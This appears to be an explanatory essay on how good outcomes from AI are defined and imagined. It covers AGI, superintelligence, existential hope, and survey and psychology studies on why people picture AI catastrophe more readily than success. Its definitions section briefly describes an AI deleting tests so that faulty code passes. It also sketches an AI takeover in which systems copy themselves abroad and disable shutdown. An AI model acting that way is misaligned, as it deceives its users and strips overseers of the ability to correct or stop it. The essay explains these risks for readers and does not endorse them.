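# Good outcomes from AI: how they are imagined, why catastrophe comes to mind first, and what this means for safety work

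## What would count as AI turning out well?

A good outcome from artificial intelligence (AI) is a future in which people build very capable AI systems, avoid disaster and end up much better off. Philosophers, forecasters, novelists and the heads of AI companies have tried to describe such a future, but they mean quite different things by it. For some, human survival is enough. Others want health and wealth for everyone with people still in charge, and a few want something close to the best possible world.

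### Basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For example, a single AGI system could keep a company's accounts, write its software and draft its contracts as well as the employees who do those jobs now. Published definitions differ in what they require. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", whereas *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people.

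By some definitions, AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither of them named a definition or a test. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that part of the problem is that people confuse breadth of ability with level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task, while the first large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, could attempt almost anything but did most of it badly.

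*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every domain. A superintelligent system might find treatments that the world's best laboratories had missed, and be just as far ahead in law, engineering and persuasion. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished minds that only run faster than ours from minds that differ in kind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any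 human insight.

In the United States, "superintelligence" now also has a confusing official meaning. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, including a government chatbot that answers questions about passports (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Researchers still use the word for something beyond human ability.

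*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend, or good aims more broadly. If a programmer asks an AI to make a faulty program pass its tests, a misaligned system might delete the tests instead of repairing the program. Bengio and colleagues note that the intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Those intentions may not be good. An AI that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is aligned with its user but bad for nearly everyone else.

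An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. They might, for example, copy themselves onto computers in many countries, disable every means of shutting them down, and then decide who gets energy, land and factories. The Singularity Institute, an early research organisation on AI risk, traced the danger to indifference rather than hatred, since people need scarce resources to survive and AI systems may have other uses for those resources. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI could cause this, and Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" version, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in control.

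An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The definition includes lost potential because of cases like one in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015). A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and watches everyone so closely that no rebellion can start. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. Most of the damage happens when the regime takes control, long before the extinction.

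### Forecasts, recommendations, end states and transitions

People who write about good AI futures move without warning between forecasts of what will happen, recommendations about what people should do, descriptions of society once the changes have settled down, and accounts of the transition from today's AI to that society. Their critics often attack one of these when the author meant another.

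Vinge's essay forecasts that greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030. It describes the transition as a runaway process, probably faster than any earlier technical revolution. In the best end state Vinge could think of, humans become their own successors, those who prefer to stay as they are are treated kindly, and lifespans have no fixed limit. The essay recommends taking seriously the work on tools that amplify human intelligence, alongside AI proper. A reader can accept any of these and reject the rest. For example, someone might find the dates about right but the best case horrible. The forecast did not settle the recommendation even for Vinge, who thought that nobody could prevent the event if it was possible, but that people could still influence how it began.

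The Singularity Institute kept its forecasts separate from its aims on principle. Its staff declined to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, because they argued that trying to influence a predetermined outcome would be pointless.

End states and transitions call for different kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has included both in its programme *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*. In 2022, one competition invited television scripts set in a positive future, and another sought detailed roadmaps to a desirable one. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are mostly about the transition. An attractive end state is no reason for optimism if there is no way to reach it, and even a safe transition may lead to a world that few people would choose to live in.

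What people can imagine differs from what they expect. Anyone who has seen a film about killer robots can picture an uprising in some detail and still think it very unlikely. Conversely, a doctor in 1900 could reasonably have expected medicine to improve greatly over the century without being able to describe an antibiotic or a brain scan. So if people find it easier to imagine bad AI futures in detail than good ones (call this difference the *imagination gap*), it does not follow that they think the bad ones are more likely, let alone that the bad ones actually are.

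### Three standards of success

The least demanding standard is the absence of catastrophe, meaning that humanity survives, no AI system or dictator takes permanent control, and later generations can still change course. A world that met this standard could still be poor, unequal and frequently at war. But it has an obvious claim to priority, because people need to be alive and able to choose their future to get anything else they want from it.

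Broad prosperity under human control is a higher standard. Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers describing what AI could do for people, give a fairly typical picture. In it, AI handles tax returns and other paperwork, and everyone has a good tutor and expert advisers. Software agents negotiate on people's behalf, which makes it easier to find a job or settle a dispute, and medical research speeds up. Once machines do most jobs, a universal basic income pays for food and housing.

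This picture holds only if people can control the AI systems and the growing economy keeps benefiting humans instead of separating from them. Rudolf and Florence grant that politics and conflict could spoil the outcome even if the technology for plenty exists. They also raise a historical worry, which I think is the most serious.

Industrialisation happened to make national power depend on a large, educated and prosperous middle class, and nobody knows whether an economy that runs on AI would do the same.

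The most demanding standard compares a future with the best one people could have reached. A *eutopia* is a future that achieves most of the attainable value. A world can be far better than ours and still fall well short of this.

In an imagined 2150, AI never took over, elected governments direct it, and the poorest person alive is healthier than a millionaire is today. There has been no catastrophe and prosperity is broad, but the society keeps a hundred billion animals in factory farms because voters slightly prefer the taste of the meat and rarely think about the animals. If animal suffering matters a great deal, this world is far from the best available, since its citizens could end the suffering by giving up very little.

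Avoiding catastrophe is clearly different from reaching a near-best future only while people can still change course, as the voters in the example can. *Are existential risks just about humanity* asks the more general question of what happens if humanity keeps its potential but does not use it well. If the society instead handed its farming laws to machines that no later generation could overrule, most of the attainable value might be gone for good. That would be an existential catastrophe, however comfortable the people were.

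A future that meets a stricter standard may also fail a looser one. In Vinge's best case, the people who remain unaltered might only appear to be in control. Someone could consider that a near-best future, but anyone who insists on human control would call it a failure. Such disagreements are one reason the philosopher William MacAskill proposes "viatopia", an intermediate society on track for a near-best future.

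### Existential hope

Most of the vocabulary in this area describes things going wrong. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came to a word for the opposite while trying to fix the definition of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential. But a totalitarian regime could take over the Earth and leave humanity a slight chance of escape. If humanity did escape, the loss would not have been permanent, so the takeover would apparently not count as an existential catastrophe, even though it is exactly the kind of event people should try to prevent.

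Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

As an invented example, suppose a flourishing future has a value of 100 and every other future has a value of 0. If the regime's arrival cuts the chance of flourishing from 60% to 3%, expected value falls from 60 to 3. That 95% loss makes the takeover an existential catastrophe, even if people later escape. If the regime then closes off the last way out, expected value falls to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people instead escape and recover their old prospects, it rises back to 60.

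A rise of that kind is an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event that leaves "much more expected value after the event than before". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe. *Existential hope* is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves also treats the eucatastrophe as the natural inverse of the catastrophe.

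On this definition, a eucatastrophe is an improvement in prospects, and the good world itself may be a long way off. A reliable method for aligning superintelligent systems could qualify on the day researchers found it, depending on how likely a good future had seemed beforehand. Pessimists have the most room for existential hope, because the lower the initial chance of a good future, the more a discovery can multiply expected value. Raising that chance from 5% to 90% would multiply expected value by eighteen, while raising it from 80% to 90% would increase it by only an eighth.

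In their definition, Cotton-Barratt and Ord let "value" stand for whatever we care about and assume objective probabilities. Nobody has an agreed scale of value or a set of objective probabilities for the future of AI, so the definition is more useful for describing the kind of event people are looking for than for measuring one.

### From the "last invention" to existential risk

Hope and fear about thinking machines are both old. Muehlhauser (2012) begins a timeline of the worry with the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, and Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing calling machine intelligence a "new danger" in 1951. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, thought the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race. By 1965 Good sounded more hopeful, and opened that year's paper with the claim that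 human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the line often omit the proviso. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Bostrom's interests also widened to include risk. *The Misfit Prodigy* recounts that in 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, for people who hoped to improve human biology radically, and was studying existential risks by 2001. Rudolf and Florence trace the AI safety movement to a mailing list where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others hoped for an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe. Its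 successors work mainly on what could go wrong. The first chapter of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is on risk assessment. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its share prospectus.

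Rudolf and Florence offer several reasons why the hopes shrank. Some researchers think extinction is so likely and so near that they have no time for anything else. People who work on policy avoid talk that sounds like science fiction, for fear of looking odd. Improvements in AI also gave researchers concrete technical problems to work on. Of these reasons, only the belief in likely extinction is a judgement about the odds. Official reports also have a narrower remit. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on emerging risks because governments wanted an assessment of them, and they state that AI can also bring significant benefits. How much attention a field gives to disaster is therefore weak evidence of how likely its members think disaster is.

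## Do people imagine catastrophe more readily than success?

Pollsters usually ask people what they expect from AI or how worried they are about it, and seldom what they can picture. The most direct evidence therefore comes from a small set of interviews with students in Hungary. The students described disasters more easily than successes, but they mostly did not expect the disasters to happen.

### Sixty interviews in Budapest

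For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They wanted people without expert knowledge, so they excluded STEM students and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction.

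The students imagined a negative and a positive long-term future involving AI and robots, whether or not they thought either was likely. They said what they expected in a separate part of the interview, so the researchers could compare the imagined futures with the expected ones.

Many students drew on films to describe the negative future. One described a world in flames where people run from robots, followed by a robot dictatorship, and said this probably came from a film they couldn't name. Another just said "Like the Matrix!", after the film in which machines keep people inside a simulated world. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand like this. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about machines that set out to exterminate humanity. A student who worried about people having nothing useful left to do mentioned *WALL-E*, in which robots do everything for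 humans who hardly leave their chairs.

The positive futures were usually shorter and vaguer. One student said that health care and education would be much better and that every country would be safer. Others imagined a house that obeys spoken commands, or robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes. Convenience was by far the most common theme. The students named very few films that show a good future, and *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium* were odd examples. In *Elysium*, the rich have near-perfect medicine on a space station while everyone else lives on a ruined Earth.

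Some students did imagine a good future in detail. They drew on their own ideas, news about AI, video games, or the pleasant opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong.

More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about, and a smaller group said the positive one was. Vicsek and Pinter suspect some of this smaller group of wishful thinking. One student, for example, said the positive future was easier to imagine because it seemed more likely and because they wanted it to happen. Vicsek and Pinter may be right, but they are discounting answers that count against the main finding, so they need a separate measure of how much each student could say. They compared the students' claims with how fully and vividly the students described each future, but they give no figures for this.

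Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight students said that it had not influenced their views, but seven of those eight had mentioned it anyway. Students could be influenced without having watched the films. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

The bad futures also involved much larger changes than the good ones. They had conscious machines, uprisings and the collapse of civilisation, and the students usually placed them 100 to 200 years away. The good futures were mostly like the present with better appliances, such as a robot that washes the dishes. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing a completely transformed bad world with a good world in which little has changed. It would be useful to know whether students also struggle to imagine modest bad futures, such as one in which a faulty AI system keeps rejecting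 people's rental applications.

However, most of the students thought the film dystopias were exaggerated and unlikely to happen in that form. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. They typically thought the films exaggerate a real problem, such as people depending too much on machines. More of the students thought a moderately good future, with robots helping around the house, was achievable. **So the future they could describe most easily was generally the one they thought less likely.** A few had even become more positive about AI because the films seemed so relentlessly negative.

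The second set of interviews suggests that experience with real AI changes what people draw on when they imagine it. In 2021 and 2022, some students had used nothing more advanced than voice assistants such as Siri. By 2024 and 2025, many had tried ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. But many still found it hard to imagine the future, and some thought that fluent chatbots had partly proved the films right. The two groups were different students, so some of the change may come from who took part.

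Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that their sample of sixty young, educated, non-technical people in one capital city cannot represent the public. They point out that such people may be less afraid of AI than others, but have probably seen more dystopian stories than older generations. The interviewers also asked about robots and AI together, which may have brought film robots to mind more often than asking about AI alone would have.

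### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

Stories about AI are not all bleak. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and nonfiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI could help people live much longer, but someone who replaces one body part after another might lose their identity along the way.
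- **Ease and obsolescence.** Machines could free people from work, which also means that nobody needs the workers.
- **Gratification and alienation.** AI could satisfy people's desires so well that they lose interest in each other. A perfect artificial friend might leave someone with no human ones.
- **Dominance and uprising.** AI could give its owners power over their enemies, and then turn on the owners.

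Control links each hope to its fear. An army of obedient robots protects its owners only for as long as it obeys them.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) then tested these ideas on the British public in an online survey of 1,078 people, with answers weighted to represent the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI judged eight statements, one for each hope and fear, which appeared in random order without being labelled good or bad. The statement for ease was that AI might make daily life easier because computers could do more tasks. The statement for uprising was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us.

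Respondents ticked the ideas they had come across, then rated each on ten-point scales for how concerned or excited they felt and how likely they thought it was to come true. The table shows the percentage who chose one of the three points at either end of each scale.

| Idea | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
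| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

The British respondents had heard of the hopes nearly as often as the fears. The widest gap in awareness was between uprising and dominance, and immortality was better known than its paired fear, inhumanity. Their feelings leaned much more heavily toward worry. Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried, and even the hope of a perfect friend worried nearly three times as many people as it excited.

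Their expectations showed the opposite pattern. In three of the four pairs, more people thought the hope was likely than thought the fear was, and in the fourth, gratification and alienation tied. People can worry most about the less likely outcome, as a homeowner may think a burglary unlikely and still worry about it more than they look forward to a quiet evening.

Dominance is hard to count as a hope, because smarter weapons are a hope mainly for their owners, and someone who expects them is not necessarily an optimist. Even without dominance and its paired fear, the hopes are rated at least as likely as the fears.

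The survey has some weaknesses as a test of the imagination gap. Recognising a ready-made sentence is much easier than inventing a future, so people who had heard of all four hopes might still be unable to describe a good society. The uprising statement describes computers more powerful than us but does not mention rebellion or harm, and such computers could in principle be kind. Cave and colleagues also admit that their wording for obsolescence, which covered relationships as well as jobs, overlapped with alienation.

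### What comes to mind first

People mention science fiction much less when asked what AI is than when asked to imagine a terrible future. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. About 8% expressed anxiety instead of explaining AI, sometimes in a single word such as "creepy".

Chatbots have since become a more familiar example of AI. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About three in ten named chatbots. About one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and only 3% or 4% gave a negative view of AI.

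So most Americans do not think of a machine uprising whenever someone mentions AI. But respondents were asked for a technology, which makes "ChatGPT" a more natural answer than "the end of the world".

### What Americans expect

Americans are still more pessimistic than optimistic about AI. In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected the good and bad effects to be equal and 13% were not sure. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Among adults under 30, the most pessimistic age group, 48% expected a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 or over.

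The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* gives very similar results, with 42% of Americans expecting AI to be bad for the country over the next decade and 17% expecting it to be good.

Whether pessimists appear to be a majority depends partly on which answers a poll offers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% said it would do more good than harm. Pew also let people answer that the effects would balance out, and nearly a third did.

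People who expect AI to have a bad effect on society usually have in mind something far short of extinction. In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought it very important for the government to protect workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who worried mainly about losing work and could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. *The Terminator* also came up, as a story that "people relate to", but the detailed picture was of trucks on a familiar road and the loss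 of an ordinary job.

Americans are also more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents harming it, by 52% to 33% in the Quinnipiac poll.

Polls about human extinction produce the most dramatic headlines. Politico's September 2026 poll, conducted online by the research firm Public First with 2,064 adults, found that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. The 63% therefore includes many people who may think humanity will probably survive. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but people can have that concern and still expect humanity to survive.

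Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll that asked more directly about likelihood. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. 25% of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI off that list.

Believing that humanity will probably die out does not seem to affect those voters' priorities in the way one would expect, and it is hard to know why. Perhaps they gave a quick answer to a question they had never thought about, or were imagining something centuries away. They may also believe that nothing they do will matter. In the British survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and Theusch said much the same.

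News coverage may have raised the September figures, because Public First polled just as current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone. But the poll Jain describes took place more than three months earlier, and Quinnipiac's results on harm in daily life had hardly changed since March, so the pessimism was there before those headlines.

Some of the worry about AI may reflect a general readiness to worry about the end of the world. In an older poll, YouGov found that 18% of US adult citizens were very concerned about AI ending the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned. YouGov had reworded its questions to avoid steering people towards fear, which barely changed the results. But AI ranked only fifth of nine possible causes of extinction by the share of people at least somewhat concerned.

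Some questions about AI draw optimistic answers. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reports a HarrisX poll from July 2026 in which 56% of 2,011 registered voters viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably. In addition, 72% agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks, which is close to what the Budapest students imagined. A voter can like the chatbot that drafts their emails and still think that AI will be bad for the country in 20 years. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found optimism about scientific advances, although pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

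### Who defaults to catastrophe?

All these figures come from Hungary, the United Kingdom and the United States, and people elsewhere may see AI differently. Cave and colleagues were surprised that the British disliked the idea of AI as a perfect friend, and noted that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about it. Their source for the comparison is a Royal Society report based on four workshops in Cambridge and London, which is weaker evidence than a survey with the same questions in each country.

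Even the four pairs of hopes and fears come from English-language Western stories. Hungary offers little independent evidence, because Hollywood dominates science fiction there too and none of the Budapest students mentioned a Hungarian example. Vicsek and Pinter note that earlier studies found more distinctive ideas about AI in some Asian countries.

The evidence that people default to catastrophe is much stronger for the stories they tell than for what they expect to happen. Young non-expert students in Budapest, asked for a story about the distant future, could tell a bad one more easily than a good one, but they mostly thought the bad story would not come true. Americans do lean towards expecting harm from AI, but many of them are thinking of job losses or human misuse. Only a minority, though still tens of millions of adults, think AI will probably destroy humanity. In the Politico poll,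 17% called this almost certain, and in the poll Jain describes, 27% called it likely.

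## Why is a good future harder to picture?

The students in Budapest took much of their picture of a bad future from films, so the imagination gap may exist partly because film-makers have given them more disasters than successes to borrow. That leaves open why film-makers prefer disasters, and why people find it hard to describe a good society without a film to help them. Psychologists, essayists and the head of an AI company have offered other explanations, most of which would apply just as well to a future without AI.

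### Stories need something to go wrong

If engineers built a superintelligent system that worked as they intended, and everyone became healthier and richer over the next thirty years, that would be wonderful to live through but very hard to turn into a film. A system that attacks its makers gives the screenwriter a villain, a chase and a final battle. After decades of such films, people can picture an AI disaster by remembering one they have seen, but they have to invent most of a success for themselves.

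Happy endings don't help much in picturing a good future, because stories usually stop where the happiness starts. Fairy tales, for example, end with the wedding and don't show the marriage. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky says *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are probably the most successful utopias in modern fiction. Even in these, most of the action happens where an advanced civilisation meets a hostile one, so the audience sees little of ordinary life back home.

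In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) coined the term "good-story bias" for what this may do to people's judgement. If people learn from films and novels which futures are realistic, they will overestimate the chances of futures that make good stories. Bostrom's example of a bad story is humanity going extinct without warning and with nobody to replace it. That would make a dull film, but it may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots.

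The example shows that good-story bias favours exciting futures, whether good or bad, over boring ones. Someone who corrects for it should think a robot war less likely and the boring futures more likely, including both a century of steady medical progress and the sudden extinction. Bostrom thought the correction might even increase the total probability assigned to existential catastrophe. The bias can therefore explain why people think of *The Terminator* first, but it doesn't imply that they should be more hopeful.

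Films can also affect people who don't believe them. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* describes people who respond to a question about advanced AI by asking whether AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky writes that the film "is not believed, but it is cognitively available". People treat it like a historical case from another planet and wonder whether the same thing will happen here.

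Yudkowsky adds that stories cannot express uncertainty. A novelist has to decide what the hero is carrying and cannot say "I don't know", as a forecaster can. Yudkowsky shows how odd a story with probabilities would be in a parody where the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Readers of an ordinary story get one fully detailed future, and may then ask whether that particular future will happen.

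Yudkowsky measures the mistake in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. Singling out a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* might take 100 bits. Someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped the first 98.

Yudkowsky reports anecdotally that when he brings up advanced AI, the first thing people mention is a film or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. The Budapest interviews fit the account better, because most of the students brought up science fiction even though they thought its disasters were unlikely. But fiction can't be the whole explanation. Cave and Dihal found a hope corresponding to each fear in the 300 works they studied, so writers have supplied some material for imagining good futures, and people could also draw on other sources.

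### Bad news and easy examples

*Negativity bias* is the tendency to give bad things more attention and weight than good things of the same size. Losing a £20 note may spoil a morning more than finding one improves it. *Availability* is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. After news of a plane crash, flying feels more dangerous, although the risk has hardly changed.

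The two can reinforce each other through the news. If readers prefer bad news, editors have a reason to publish more of it, and readers then have more bad examples to remember.

The best evidence that readers prefer negative news comes from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story by showing them to different readers at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials, with about 105,000 versions of stories and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. Because the headlines were assigned at random, the wording must have caused the difference.

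The effect is small. A headline that would have attracted 1,000 clicks attracts about 1,023 with one more negative word. That difference could still matter to an editor who chooses thousands of headlines a year. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* covers how readers then pass articles on to other people. The extra sharing gives journalists a further reason to write negative articles.

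The Upworthy trials compared headlines for the same story, so they show how people choose what to read. None of this evidence measures what people can imagine, and a preference for gloomy headlines doesn't stop anyone from describing a good future.

Availability can also make a disaster harder to imagine if it is worse than any people have seen. Yudkowsky (2008) suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has experienced it. People tend to treat the worst hazard they remember as the worst that can happen. For example, once a dam stops the regular small floods, they build houses on the flood plain, and the rare large flood then does far more damage.

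Films probably supply the missing experience, since millions of people have watched a machine uprising on screen even though nobody remembers a real one. People's examples of technology making life better are mostly real and mostly modest, such as washing machines, vaccines and phones with maps. This difference may explain why the students' bad futures were so much bigger than their good ones.

### My future and my country's

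When psychologists asked people about their own future and their country's, they found that most people were fairly cheerful about their own lives. Paying more attention to bad things therefore can't alone explain gloom about the future, because it would make people gloomy about their own lives too.

In *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar (2018) ran five experiments with 691 participants in total, using a future fluency task. Participants had one minute to list as many things as they could that excited them about the future, or that worried them. They did this for their own future and their country's, and for the next week, the next year and the next five to ten years. The number of answers shows how easily each kind of thought comes to mind, so the task is a fairly direct measure of the imagination gap.

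The American participants listed more things that excited them than worried them about their own future, and did the opposite for their country's future. The same pattern appeared for the distant future and in a Canadian sample.

Later experiments measured this difference. In *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking*, Peña and Rajaram gave students at Stony Brook University in New York five minutes to list worries about the future of the United States and five minutes to list things about it that excited them. Students who had first played a simple video game listed an average of 5.8 worries and 4.5 exciting things. Those who had first read neutral examples, such as a discovery by archaeologists, listed 5.6 and 3.9. So the students could think of good things that might happen to their country, but they thought of bad ones more easily.

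Peña and Rajaram also tried to remove the difference by showing some students positive examples before the task, and told some of them that the examples came from other students. The students still listed more worries, by about the same margin. This was after excluding people who didn't rate the positive examples as positive, which should have made an effect easier to find. If people merely lacked positive examples, providing some should have helped. However, the students read them for only two minutes, and a lifetime of films and news might have a stronger influence.

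Psychologists disagree about why people treat their own future and their country's future differently. Hirst and Topçu, in *Scripts, Agents, and Interpretations*, suggest that people have a script for a life but not for a country. A typical teenager expects to find a job, marry, have children and retire, and most of these events are happy. People remember their country's history as a series of wars and political conflicts, and they expect more of the same.

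The counts in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* support this idea. Americans listed an average of 2.99 negative and 2.04 positive events in their country's future. They listed 3.69 negative and 2.58 positive events in its past, nearly the same ratio. Their gloomy view of the future may come largely from their view of history.

Having little control over the future may also make a good one harder to picture. In an earlier study that Hirst and Topçu describe, Americans who thought their nation had caused more of its own past also imagined a better future for it. A person can choose to study or to move house, but has very little control over a whole country and even less over AI. But control can't explain everything. In a three-country comparison, Americans thought their country had more control over its future than Chinese or Turkish participants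 thought theirs did, yet the Chinese participants were the most optimistic.

Berntsen and Rubin (2024), in *Collectives Closer to the Self Are Anticipated to Have a Brighter Future*, doubt there is a sharp line between personal and collective futures. They asked 299 people to imagine the futures of their family and their country, and found that people were more positive about a group if it was more central to their identity. They then asked another 310 people to choose one group that mattered a lot to who they were and one that hardly mattered. People expected more good than bad for the important group, but not for the unimportant one.

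If Berntsen and Rubin are right, people should be much less hopeful about humanity in the distant future than about their own children. But distance would only remove their optimism, so something else, such as what they know of history, must make them pessimistic.

The split between personal and national futures is not universal. *Self-Positivity Bias Strong in US, Absent in China* reports that people in China who did a similar listing task had balanced views of their country's future. *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright* (Wang, Mert and colleagues, 2026) also found no split when 226 students at Peking University imagined specific events. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the students rated events 10 to 15 years away at an average of 5.36 for their own lives and 5.67 for China, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A second study with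 220 other adults found much the same result.

Wang and colleagues assigned each person to imagine only one of the two futures, because people who compare the two might feel obliged to speak well of their country. Some of that pressure may have remained. The researchers mention other possible reasons for the optimism, including strong national identity, satisfaction with the state of the country, and positive news coverage. If news coverage does matter, Western journalism may partly cause the gloom in Western countries.

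The wording of the question also matters. *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* (Yao, Multhaup and Salter, 2025) reviews earlier work and lists one exception to the usual American pessimism. Participants in that study simply listed events that might happen to the United States over the next 50 years, then rated them, and showed no overall bias. Asking separately for hopes and worries may therefore make people look more pessimistic than they are, since someone can have many worries about a country and still expect it to do well.

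These studies were about countries, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. People have no history of a world with superintelligence to extend and no familiar sequence of happy events to draw on, which may be why they turn to films instead.

### Why utopias put readers off

When writers do describe a very good world, readers often dislike it. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, tested this by collecting the most appealing utopias from books, writing some more, and asking several hundred people to rate them out of 5. No utopia averaged as high as 4.

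Karnofsky thinks descriptions of utopia have three common faults:

- **They sound dull.** People get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and many friendships from facing them together. Even jokes are usually at someone's expense. Without conflict, it is hard to see what anyone would do or talk about.
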